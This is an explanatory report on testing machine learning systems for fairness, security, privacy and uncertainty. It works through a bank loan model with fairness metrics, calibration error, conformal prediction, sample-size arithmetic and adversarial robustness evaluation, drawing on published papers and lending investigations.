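# Uneven testing of fairness, security, privacy and uncertainty in deployed machine learning systems

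## What does it mean to test a machine learning system for more than accuracy?

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them. Lenders use it to screen loan applications, carmakers to detect pedestrians and shops to recommend products, and chatbots depend on it entirely. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines testing such a system as any activity that aims to find differences between how the system behaves and how it is required to behave.

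Developers mostly test whether a system gives the right answers (correctness) and how fast it runs. A system can do well on both and still treat one group of people worse than another (fairness), fail when someone deliberately tries to fool it (security), leak personal records (privacy), or report more confidence in its predictions than is justified (uncertainty). Fairness, security, privacy and uncertainty are each a property, which is a requirement that a system should meet. Engineers also call a property a "quality attribute" or "non-functional requirement". A test case is a single check with an input, a procedure and a condition for passing. A test suite is the set of test cases that a team runs on a system, usually rerunning them after each change.

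### Rules that nobody wrote

A bank might screen applications with a hand-written rule that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. A tester can read the rule, enter one applicant at 39% and another at 41%, and know beforehand what should happen to each. The source of the correct result is called the test oracle. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing neural networks against requirements, explains that engineers working on critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices have to trace each test back to the requirement it supports.

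Now the bank replaces the rule with a model trained on past loans. The algorithm infers its rules from data instead of having engineers write them, which is how Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, distinguish machine learning from traditional software. The model may combine forty fields in a way that no document describes, so the tester can't look up the correct decision for the applicant at 41%. Nor can the tester check the decision against the outcome, because nobody knows yet whether this person will repay. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an especially bad case of what software engineers call the oracle problem, because people build these systems to answer questions whose answers they don't have. Faults can also occur in more places, including the code, the library underneath it and a mislabelled column in the training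 data.

Requirements are harder to define formally for images and other sensor data than for loan applications, which have named fields. Nobody can write a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

Engineers instead state requirements about data. They can demand that the training records be fresh, complete and correctly labelled, and that the model reach a certain score on a chosen set of examples. For systems built on language models, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), the evaluation set, with its scoring rules and thresholds, increasingly serves as the specification. If nobody adds a fairness or privacy check to that set, the system has no fairness or privacy requirement that can be tested.

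### A loan model from requirements to monitoring

Openja and colleagues, following a scheme from Microsoft, divide the work on a machine learning system into nine activities: requirements, data collection, cleaning, labelling, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. For the bank's new model, the first activity sets the requirement that it estimate, from an application, the probability that the applicant will default. The bank will approve anyone whose probability is below a cutoff.

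To prepare its data, the bank collects its old loans, removes duplicates and errors, and labels each loan "repaid" or "defaulted". The bank knows outcomes only for people it approved, so the records don't show how refused applicants would have done. A careless team might also use the loan officer's decision as the label instead of the outcome, which would train the model to imitate the officer. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged something similar about the lender Earnest, saying its models were trained on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions.

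Feature engineering turns each application into columns that the algorithm can use, such as income, existing debt, years in the job and perhaps the college attended. These choices matter. Upstart, a US lending platform, once grouped colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students, but later switched to the average income of their graduates, according to the law firm Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

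In training, the algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the old loans. The bank then evaluates the model on loans it kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these loans for which the model predicts the outcome correctly. Suppose there are 10,000 such loans and borrowers repaid 9,000 of them. A model that predicts repayment for everybody is 90% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of the 1,000 loans that weren't repaid. A single accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence even of how well a model predicts. A careful evaluator would also use loans from a later period than the training data, because economic conditions change.

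At deployment, the engineers move the model into the bank's application system and check that it still gives the same scores as in the laboratory. Monitoring then compares its predictions with what borrowers do, which can take years to become clear.

US bank regulators describe a similar sequence in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. They generally expect validation before a model's first use, but accept that an urgent business need may reverse the order. They don't count deterministic rule-based software as a model, so the guidance covers the learned replacement for the old 40% rule but not the rule itself. The guidance also excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable standards.

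### Four properties that an accuracy score can hide

Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, define **fairness** as the capability to produce results "not biased towards certain populations". The loan model fails this test if, among people who would have repaid, it refuses Black applicants more often than white ones. Overall accuracy can easily hide this. If 1,000 of the 10,000 test loans belong to a minority group, 200 extra mistakes within that group lower overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

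A model can disadvantage a racial group even if no column in its data mentions race. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Fairness can also be measured in more than one way. Upstart checks whether approval rates differ between groups and, separately, whether its model overestimates the default risk of a protected group. A model can pass either check and fail the other. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no consensus on how to define fairness, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* still lists it among the qualities that lack an agreed definition or scale.

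**Security** is a system's resistance to people who deliberately manipulate its inputs or training data, or gain unauthorized access. For example, a loan broker might submit hundreds of nearly identical applications, note which answers turn a refusal into an approval, and coach clients to give those answers even when they are false. The model may still be perfectly accurate on honest applications.

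Security is easily confused with robustness, which means keeping performance when inputs are noisy, unusual or altered. If an applicant mistakenly enters a monthly income in the box for annual income, the model should cope, if only by flagging the entry. Zhang and colleagues measure robustness as the drop in correctness after a disturbance. A tester could add random typing errors to the 10,000 applications and see accuracy fall from 90% to 89%. This small drop is reassuring about typing errors, but it is almost no evidence that the model can withstand the broker, who is looking for one change that works every time. Low robustness is also only one cause of insecurity, since a rival can copy the model by collecting its answers without distorting any inputs. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless limit their survey to the part of security that overlaps with robustness, so any count of "security testing"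 depends on how much of security the person counting includes.

**Privacy** concerns what the system reveals about people. In the example, an outsider who knows some facts about a neighbour might infer from the model's responses that the neighbour's record was in the training data, and therefore that the neighbour once borrowed from this bank. Definitions differ over whose data they cover. Lewis and colleagues look at whether outputs can be traced to personal information in the inputs, whereas the formal definition that Zhang and colleagues adopt protects training records.

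Privacy and security overlap, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) includes privacy attacks in its classification of attacks on AI. But either can fail without the other. The broker defeats the model's security without learning anything about another customer. If the bank explains refusals by showing "similar past applicants" and displays real records, it breaches privacy without an attacker.

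Testing **uncertainty** means checking whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 2,000 loan applicants a 3% chance of default, and 180 of them (9%) default. If the model still ranked everyone in the right order, and the bank simply approves the safest-looking applicants, the error changes no approval or refusal. But the interest rate that the bank calculated from the 3% is far too low. Lewis and colleagues' list of 30 attributes includes fairness, privacy and resistance to malicious use, but has no separate entry for uncertainty. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, quote a workshop participant who called the measuring and recording of uncertainty in monitoring "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

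Testing a model alone misses some of these failures. Relman Colfax warns that if a lender's marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants, a fairness test that finds no problem with the underwriting model should offer little comfort. Lewis and colleagues describe the same gap inside organisations, where the people who build a model often never learn the requirements of the system it will go into.

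### Four activities that people call testing

The terms for testing AI have no settled definitions, and NIST, the US standards agency, has been asking the public how to define "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" for AI. People use these terms for at least four activities, which produce very different evidence.

Test cases in code are small programs that engineers keep with the product's code. One might submit a loan application with no income and check that the software reports an error. Another might check that a computed score matches the expected one to a few decimal places, because randomness and rounding can change the result slightly. A team could also write a fairness test that calculates approval rates by group on a fixed dataset and fails if the gap exceeds a limit. The test file serves as a record of what was tested, and outsiders can read it if the code is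 public, but banks almost never publish their code.

Evaluation before release means running the finished model on data chosen for the purpose and judging the results. A developer may publish the results in a release report, such as a model card, and NIST is drafting a standard for public documentation of models and datasets. A bank more often files its results internally. The regulators' guidance acknowledges that a bank that buys a model from a vendor may not receive the underlying code or data, so even the bank may have only part of the evidence.

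An audit is an examination against stated criteria, often by an outside body. After an advocacy group published concerns about Upstart's use of education data, the company agreed in December 2020 with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its lending model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found no quantitative evidence that any single input acted as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but it found lower approval rates for Black applicants, a disparity that does not by itself establish a legal violation. It also identified a likely alternative model with a smaller disparity. Upstart had updated its model before that analysis was finished, so the firm could recommend only methods for future versions, not a specific replacement. A published audit probably leaves the richest public record of the four, but it describes only one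 version of a system at one time.

Monitoring means measuring a system once it is at least partly in use. Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Of the four properties in this report, only security has its own category. Monitoring produces logs, alerts and internal reports, which companies have reasons to keep private that are unrelated to hiding bad results. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent disclosure.

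### When there is no public trace

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the algorithm. The New York State Department of Financial Services, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), found that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had a fair lending programme meant to prevent its policy and statistical model from producing discriminatory outcomes. The department ran its own regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no violation of fair lending law. The existence of a programme is weaker evidence than a record of particular tests, but it is much more than the couple could have seen from outside the bank.

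Earnest is the opposite case. The Massachusetts office alleged that the lender had failed to test its models for disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes from a rule that looks neutral. The company settled, so this remains an allegation. A member of the public looking for a fairness test of either lender's model would have found little information, and it took an investigator with legal powers to tell the two lenders apart. Relman Colfax report that many financial companies have tested for discrimination for years, but that practice varies across the industry and very few public documents describe the usual methods in detail. The absence of a public record therefore doesn't show whether a lender tests its models.

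Public code repositories pose a related problem, because researchers can read their tests but often can't tell who uses the software. Openja and colleagues started from 29,972 machine learning repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and took the 500 with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They kept projects that contained a model, had at least five test files, had been active for a year and had made at least one release. After a further filter for programming language, 11 remained. Stars and releases are reasonable signs of a serious project, but they don't prove that anyone runs it on real customers. The 11 include LightFM, recommendation software from the fashion retailer Lyst, and MMF, a framework that Facebook's AI researchers used in their projects. A company that builds a product on such code may add hundreds of private tests or none, and researchers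 couldn't tell which from the public test files.

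## How are fairness and uncertainty turned into tests?

The calculation in a fairness or uncertainty test usually takes a few lines of code. Deciding what to calculate and getting data on enough people are harder.

### Comparing two groups

The simplest fairness test compares approval rates between groups. The demographic parity difference is the model's approval rate for group A minus its approval rate for group B. If the bank's model approves 85% of applicants in A and 76% in B, the difference is 9 percentage points. The bank needs only decisions and group labels, so it can run the test years before it learns who repaid.

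Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call demographic parity "seriously flawed". A bank can meet it by approving qualified applicants in one group and the same percentage of unqualified applicants in the other. This can happen unintentionally when the bank has little training data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates.

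"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed a criterion called equal opportunity, which counts only qualified applicants, meaning those who would repay. The equal opportunity difference is the share of qualified applicants the model approves in group A minus the share it approves in group B. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires the model to approve would-be defaulters at the same rate in both groups. A perfect predictor passes both. But a bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the calculation leaves out the qualified applicants it wrongly turned down, whom the test is largely meant to protect.

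Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, lists these three criteria among the most common, but counts over 70 fairness metrics in one toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360. The right metric depends on how a model's mistakes affect people. For a model that predicts which hospital patients will soon be readmitted, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, would compare how often it misses high-risk patients in each group, because a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time.

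### Changing one field

In a flip test, the tester changes only the protected attribute, such as race, in an individual application, then runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that automates this. It generates applications from a description of the valid fields and reports the share whose decision changes. Flip tests avoid the oracle problem because the tester doesn't need to know the right decision for any applicant, only that the two decisions should match.

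Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 programs, 12 of them from earlier work on techniques for avoiding discrimination. Some of those techniques failed badly, in the worst case discriminating on 98% of one part of the possible inputs. Themis picks inputs at random, so it may find few discriminatory cases. A later survey, *Fairness Testing* (2022), describes newer tools that search for such cases. Aequitas alters one randomly chosen unprotected field at a time, while KOSEI tries every such field.

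A flip test can catch discrimination that group averages hide. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a lender approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group with the most savings. The demographic parity difference is zero, but race still affects how the lender treats an application.

A model can pass a flip test, which changes only a protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes, and still approve groups at different rates. If a model uses only income and savings, changing an applicant's age has no effect, but the model may still approve older people more often because they tend to have more of both. A model that never receives race as an input automatically passes a flip test on race, even if another input tends to penalise one racial group, as college default rates allegedly did at Earnest.

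Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding version, which requires the decision to stay the same after changing the attribute and everything that follows from it, which might include the college and the income. Testing this requires a causal model of how these factors affect each other, and Roy and colleagues note that such models are rarely available for health records. They tried a cruder check on artificial data, shifting the columns that carried group information towards another group's average. The check correctly identified the source of the disparity in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns, it identified the source in none of 48 cases and produced no warning. *FlipTest* (2019) avoids the need for a causal model by finding comparable people in the two groups with optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching one population to another.

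### When the groups repay at different rates

Suppose 90% of applicants in group A would repay and 80% in group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that, in each group, the model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, and 95% of the people it approves repay. Both conditions sound fair. With 1,000 applicants in each group, they imply that the model approves about 43 of the 100 applicants in group A who would not repay (43%), and about 38 of the 200 in group B (19%).

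| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Would repay, approved | 810 | 720 |
| Would default, approved | 43 | 38 |
| Approval rate | 85% | 76% |
| Share of qualified applicants approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 95% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 43% | 19% |

The equal opportunity difference is zero, but the demographic parity difference is over 9 points. The model also fails equalized odds, because it approves would-be defaulters in A at more than twice the rate of those in B.

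Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. In loan terms, let p be a group's base rate, T the share of its qualified applicants that the model approves, and V the share of its approved applicants who repay. The share of would-be defaulters that the model approves is then:

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

For group A this is 9 × 0.053 × 0.9, or about 0.43. If T and V are the same in both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless V is 100% or T is zero. A better training algorithm can't change this.

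The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed both findings. Because the reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white ones, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's criterion had to fail ProPublica's to some degree. Neither metric alone could therefore settle whether COMPAS was fair.

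Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. If a 30% score means a 30% chance of the outcome in both groups, then people with the same outcome can't also have the same average score in both groups, unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, went further and proved that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair when the groups' data differ at all, because some other criterion will always fail. However, they count almost any quantity whose average could differ between groups as a criterion, including many where nobody would call the difference unjust. The theorem is therefore no reason to skip the checks that matter for a particular decision.

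Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. In the loan example, suppose the bank tolerates a small difference in V, so that 96.5% of approved applicants repay in A and 93% in B. With T still at 90%, the model approves 29% of would-be defaulters in A and 27% in B, so the previously huge gap shrinks to two percentage points. The bank still has to find such a model, but Bell and colleagues found models that nearly met several criteria at once on five real datasets. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, but it is mainly informative as the tolerance approaches zero, not when it is a few points. Since a practical test always has some tolerance, Bell and colleagues' result is probably more useful to people who write tests.

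These proofs also take base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption, because people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study that equalised base rates by resampling hiring data. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study.

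### How many people does a fairness test need?

Suppose the bank runs an equal opportunity test on 1,000 qualified applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The model accepts 90% of the first group and 84% of the second, a gap of 6 points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary between samples, is:

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.038

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13. The test is inconclusive because the data fit both a model that treats the groups equally and one with a serious problem. Adding applicants from A would barely narrow the interval, because over 90% of the variance comes from the 100 people in B.

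With 1,000 qualified applicants in B and the same percentages, the interval is about 3 to 9 points. That is good evidence of a gap, but if the bank requires the gap to stay below 5 points, it still doesn't know whether the model passes. To get an interval of 5 to 7 points, it would need about 8,600 qualified applicants from each group.

Many fairness tests compare a single figure with a fixed limit. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They test whether chance could explain an observed gap, and switch to a Bayesian method when the counts are small. They also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, the test cannot show that it disadvantages a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the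 model refuses all of them.

One weakness of significance tests is that a team with very little data will nearly always "pass". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling a group with too little data "unresolved". In simulations, its method certified a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. For groups that stay too small, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as the features the model uses and how the organisation makes decisions in practice.

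Testing everyone together is no substitute for testing subgroups separately. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails for 15% of a small subgroup and 2% of everyone else, when the limit is 5%. If the subgroup is 1% of the population, an overall audit of 400 cases passes the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always passes it. The larger audit is more misleading about the subgroup because it measures the average failure rate more precisely, and that average is below the limit. Checking the subgroup separately with reasonable confidence would take a total sample of 31,200.

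The limit is often arbitrary. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment law, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. The model in the table passes, since 76 is 89% of 85, but it fails a 5-point limit on the demographic parity difference. A result close to the limit can also depend on the computer's arithmetic. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model to predict employment status from survey records. When they ran it in a compact number format that saves computing power, the share of people it selected rose from 45% to 54%, and the gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, so the model passed a 5-point limit it had previously failed.

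Zhang and Chu don't conclude that the compact version is fairer. Across their smaller language model and two simpler types of model, such configurations changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit and none of the other 43. So an arbitrary limit is most harmful when a team reports only "pass" or "fail". If the team sets the limit beforehand and publishes the gap with its interval, the limit is still arbitrary, but readers can apply a different one.

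### Calibration error

Uncertainty tests start from the confidence a model assigns to its predictions. To find the expected calibration error, a tester sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then makes 400 with 70% confidence and gets 72% right. Its expected calibration error is:

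0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.72 − 0.70| = 0.030 + 0.008 = 0.038

The model's confidence is off by 3.8 points on average. It is too high for the predictions with the highest confidence and slightly too low for the rest. For default probabilities, the tester instead compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed default rate.

This error depends on how the predictions are binned. If the tester puts all 1,000 predictions in one bin, average confidence is 85%, accuracy is 82.8% and the error drops to 0.022, because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. Roy and colleagues therefore calculate the error with bins of equal width and again with bins that hold equal numbers of people. They also report the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.05 in this example.

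Neither low calibration error nor high accuracy guarantees that a model is useful. A model that gives every applicant the average chance of repaying has no calibration error, but it can't tell which applicants are more likely to repay.

A low error also doesn't mean that the model's confidence is equally reliable for everyone. The 600 predictions at 95% confidence might consist of 500 for people from group A, for whom the model is right 95% of the time, and 100 for people from group B, for whom it is right 65% of the time. Calculating the error for each group separately would reveal this, but small groups tend to look worse than they are. With 100 predictions at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 2.4 points between confidence and accuracy by chance.

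Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model fairer. On artificial medical data, Roy and colleagues recalibrated each group's scores separately, which improved calibration but narrowed the equalized-odds gap in only 19 of 48 runs. Choosing a separate cutoff for each group narrowed the gap in all 48. Results might differ for real patients, but given Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, it would be surprising if one adjustment reliably fixed both calibration and the equalized-odds gap.

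### Prediction sets with a chosen success rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and it controls how often the set contains the true one. This rate is the prediction-set coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the standard procedure. For the loan model and a 90% target, it goes like this:

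1. Set aside 999 past loans that the model never saw in training.
2. Give each loan a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to what really happened. If the model put repayment at 80%, the score is 0.2 if the borrower repaid and 0.8 if the borrower defaulted.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. (The rule is to multiply the number of scores plus one by the target and round up, which here gives 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.)
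4. For a new applicant, score "repay" and "default" as if each were true, and keep every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. An applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets the set "repay", because "default" scores 0.85, which is above the threshold. For an applicant with a 55% chance, "repay" scores 0.45 and "default" scores 0.55, so the set includes both, and the loan officer can see that the prediction is uncertain.

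The guarantee follows from counting. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 999 borrowers, the score of the applicant's true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 900 of those places are at or below the threshold.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. A terrible model still reaches 90% coverage, but its sets are too large to be useful, so a tester should check set size as well as coverage. The 90% is also an average over many possible calibration samples. Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage with a single sample of 1,000 is typically between 88% and 92%. The same formula gives roughly 83% to 95% for a sample of 99.

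### Coverage for each group

Overall coverage can hide a failing group, just as overall accuracy can. If prediction sets contain the correct answer for 92% of 900 people in group A and 72% of 100 people in group B, they succeed for 828 + 72 = 900 of the 1,000 people, or 90%. In Angelopoulos and Bates's most extreme example, the sets always contain the correct answer for a group that makes up 90% of the population and never contain it for the other 10%.

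They suggest measuring coverage in each group and reporting the lowest figure, here 72%. A sample of 100 people is enough to judge this result, because the 95% interval is about 63% to 81% and the target is well outside it. The 6-point gap in the acceptance test was too small to judge from a sample of that size.

To fix the problem, the bank can run the procedure separately for each group, with one threshold for A and another for B. This guarantees 90% coverage in both, but each group now needs its own calibration data. If the bank splits its 999 loans into 900 from A and 99 from B, B's actual coverage could easily be between 83% and 95%. To get 999 loans from a group that makes up 10% of borrowers, the bank has to label about 10,000 loans drawn at random. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 combined groups, which would need almost 40,000 loans even if every group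 were equally common. With fewer than nine loans from a group, there is no score to use as the threshold for a 90% target, so the set has to include every outcome.

Equal coverage may also be the wrong goal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave people prediction sets to help them make decisions. Sets with equal coverage across groups produced more unequal results than sets with only an overall coverage guarantee. A likely reason is that a group that is harder to predict needs larger, vaguer sets to reach 90% coverage, and these sets help less. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, found the same pattern using language models in place of human decision-makers. Equal coverage often made outcomes less fair, while equal set sizes were associated with fairer outcomes.

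This is fairly good evidence about tools that advise people. It applies less clearly to systems that act on the prediction sets automatically. Forcing the sets to be small for a group whose cases are harder to predict also makes them contain the correct answer less often. A tester should probably report both coverage and average set size for each group.

### Missing labels and changing populations

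All the group comparisons require data on who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't have it, partly for legal and organisational reasons. But the data don't have to cover everyone. A bank, for example, can test on customers who volunteer the information, although they may differ from other customers. Some conformal methods need group labels only during setup. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) allows for a sensitive attribute that is hidden when the model makes predictions, and *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes earlier work with the same aim.

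A bank can also guess each person's group from a proxy such as name or address. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true acceptance rates are 90% for A and 84% for B, but a fifth of the people whom the bank assigns to B really belong to A, and 5% of those it assigns to A belong to B. If these mistakes are unrelated to the loan decisions, the measured rates are 89.7% and 85.2%. The measured gap is then 4.5 points instead of 6, and would pass a 5-point limit. If the mistakes are related to the decisions, the measured gap can be too large or too small. A bank can correct for wrong guesses if it has true labels for a small sample and can estimate how often the proxy is wrong.

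*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) trains an algorithm to find groups of people for whom coverage is poor, instead of relying on predefined groups. This may reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but according to the paper, such groups can be harder to interpret. An engineer can use a poorly covered cluster of applicants to see where the model is weak, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the bank treats women worse than men.

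Calibration and coverage also depend on future applicants resembling past ones. If the bank expands into a new region and group A falls from 90% to 50% of applicants, overall coverage in the earlier example falls from 90% to 82%, even though the model and its coverage within each group stay the same. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a similar case, in which a developer calibrates a medical model on equal numbers of infants and adults and then uses it on a population that is 95% adult.

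If the developer knows how the mix has changed, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration records that resemble the new population. Weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the medical example, 1,000 weighted calibration records would be only as informative as about 550 unweighted ones.

Weighting by type of applicant doesn't help when the link between application and outcome changes. A recession, for example, might make people with the same income and debts more likely to default. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent records more weight when data drift gradually, but the bank may wait years to learn whether recent loans default. It could use missed payments in the first few months instead, but its sets would then be calibrated for early missed payments rather than default.

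## How are security and privacy turned into tests?

To test a model's security or privacy, someone has to attack it and count how often the attack works, so the result depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the model. Fairness and calibration tests instead measure how a model treats people who aren't trying to fool it.

### Describing the attacker

A threat model states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. NIST's classification of attacks on AI (2025) lists three goals for attacks on systems that make predictions, such as the loan model: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information. For generative AI it adds misuse, which means getting around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. The attacker may be able to send queries, alter inputs, or tamper with the training data or the source code. In a white-box attack, the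 attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, while in a black-box attack they know almost nothing and usually can only send queries and read the answers.

Under one possible threat model, the loan broker who coaches clients to lie can submit 500 applications and can change what clients state about themselves but not their credit records. The broker doesn't know the model's parameters and wants to turn refusals into approvals. A different threat model requires a different test. For example, bribing an employee to relabel defaulted loans as repaid is a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data. A test that only alters applications would probably miss it.

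The threat model also limits how far the attacker can alter an input, because an application with every field changed is a different application. Zhang and colleagues call a model locally robust at an input if its prediction stays the same for every altered version within a chosen distance. The distance could be the number of fields changed or the largest change to any one field.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

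Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Suppose the loan model is right about 900 of 1,000 applications, and an attack makes it wrong about 180 of those 900. Ordinary accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 72%. The attack success rate is 20% if the tester divides by the 900 applications the model originally got right, or 18% if the tester divides by all 1,000. Two reports can therefore give different rates for the same result, and readers can't compare them without knowing which total each one used.

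A tester should also combine attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most successful attack for each input rather than the most successful one overall. If three attacks each fool the loan model on a different 60 applications, each one alone leaves accuracy at 84%, but an attacker who can use all three lowers it to 72%. That figure is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a fourth attack might lower it further.

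### A hundred tries and 300 failures

A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious problem if attempts are cheap. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

With the broker's 500 applications, it is over 99%.

Even if every attack in a test fails, an attacker who can try repeatedly may still have a good chance of success. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent trials would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). So 300 failures rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A rate just below 1% would still give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 1%, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

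Both calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts by learning from the system's answers or knows how its defences work. After 20 refusals, the broker may have worked out which field matters, so the next attempt could have a much better chance than 1%. The 63% can also be too high. If one application in 100 is easy to manipulate and the rest are impossible, trying the same application 100 times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once.

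The 300 failed attacks are also limited as evidence because they include only attacks the tester thought of. An attacker can use a trick the tester missed, and that trick may work every time.

Defences have often been tested only against weak attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation "of very limited utility" if it lacks adaptive attacks, which are designed to break the specific defence being tested. One example it gives is gradient masking. Many attacks find damaging changes to an input by using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. Some defences distort the gradients, so these attacks fail even though damaging changes still exist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed new attacks for 13 published defences, after reading each paper for reasons why the defence might fail despite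 its original evaluation. NIST also describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers until stronger attacks broke them.

If engineers change a defence after the test, they need to test it again with a new adaptive attack. Rerunning old attacks can show that known weaknesses are still fixed, but it is poor evidence that the new version would withstand an attacker who has studied it.

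Formal verification can prove that no change allowed by the threat model alters the prediction for a particular input. But it takes a lot of computation, and the proof doesn't cover changes outside the threat model.

### Ordinary software security

Banks also need encryption, passwords and access controls. Tests of these usually have a clear expected result, such as rejecting a request without a valid password. NIST treats attacks on the platform that runs a model as a matter for traditional cybersecurity and concentrates on attacks that exploit how models learn from data. A test labelled "security" in a project's code may cover only traditional cybersecurity.

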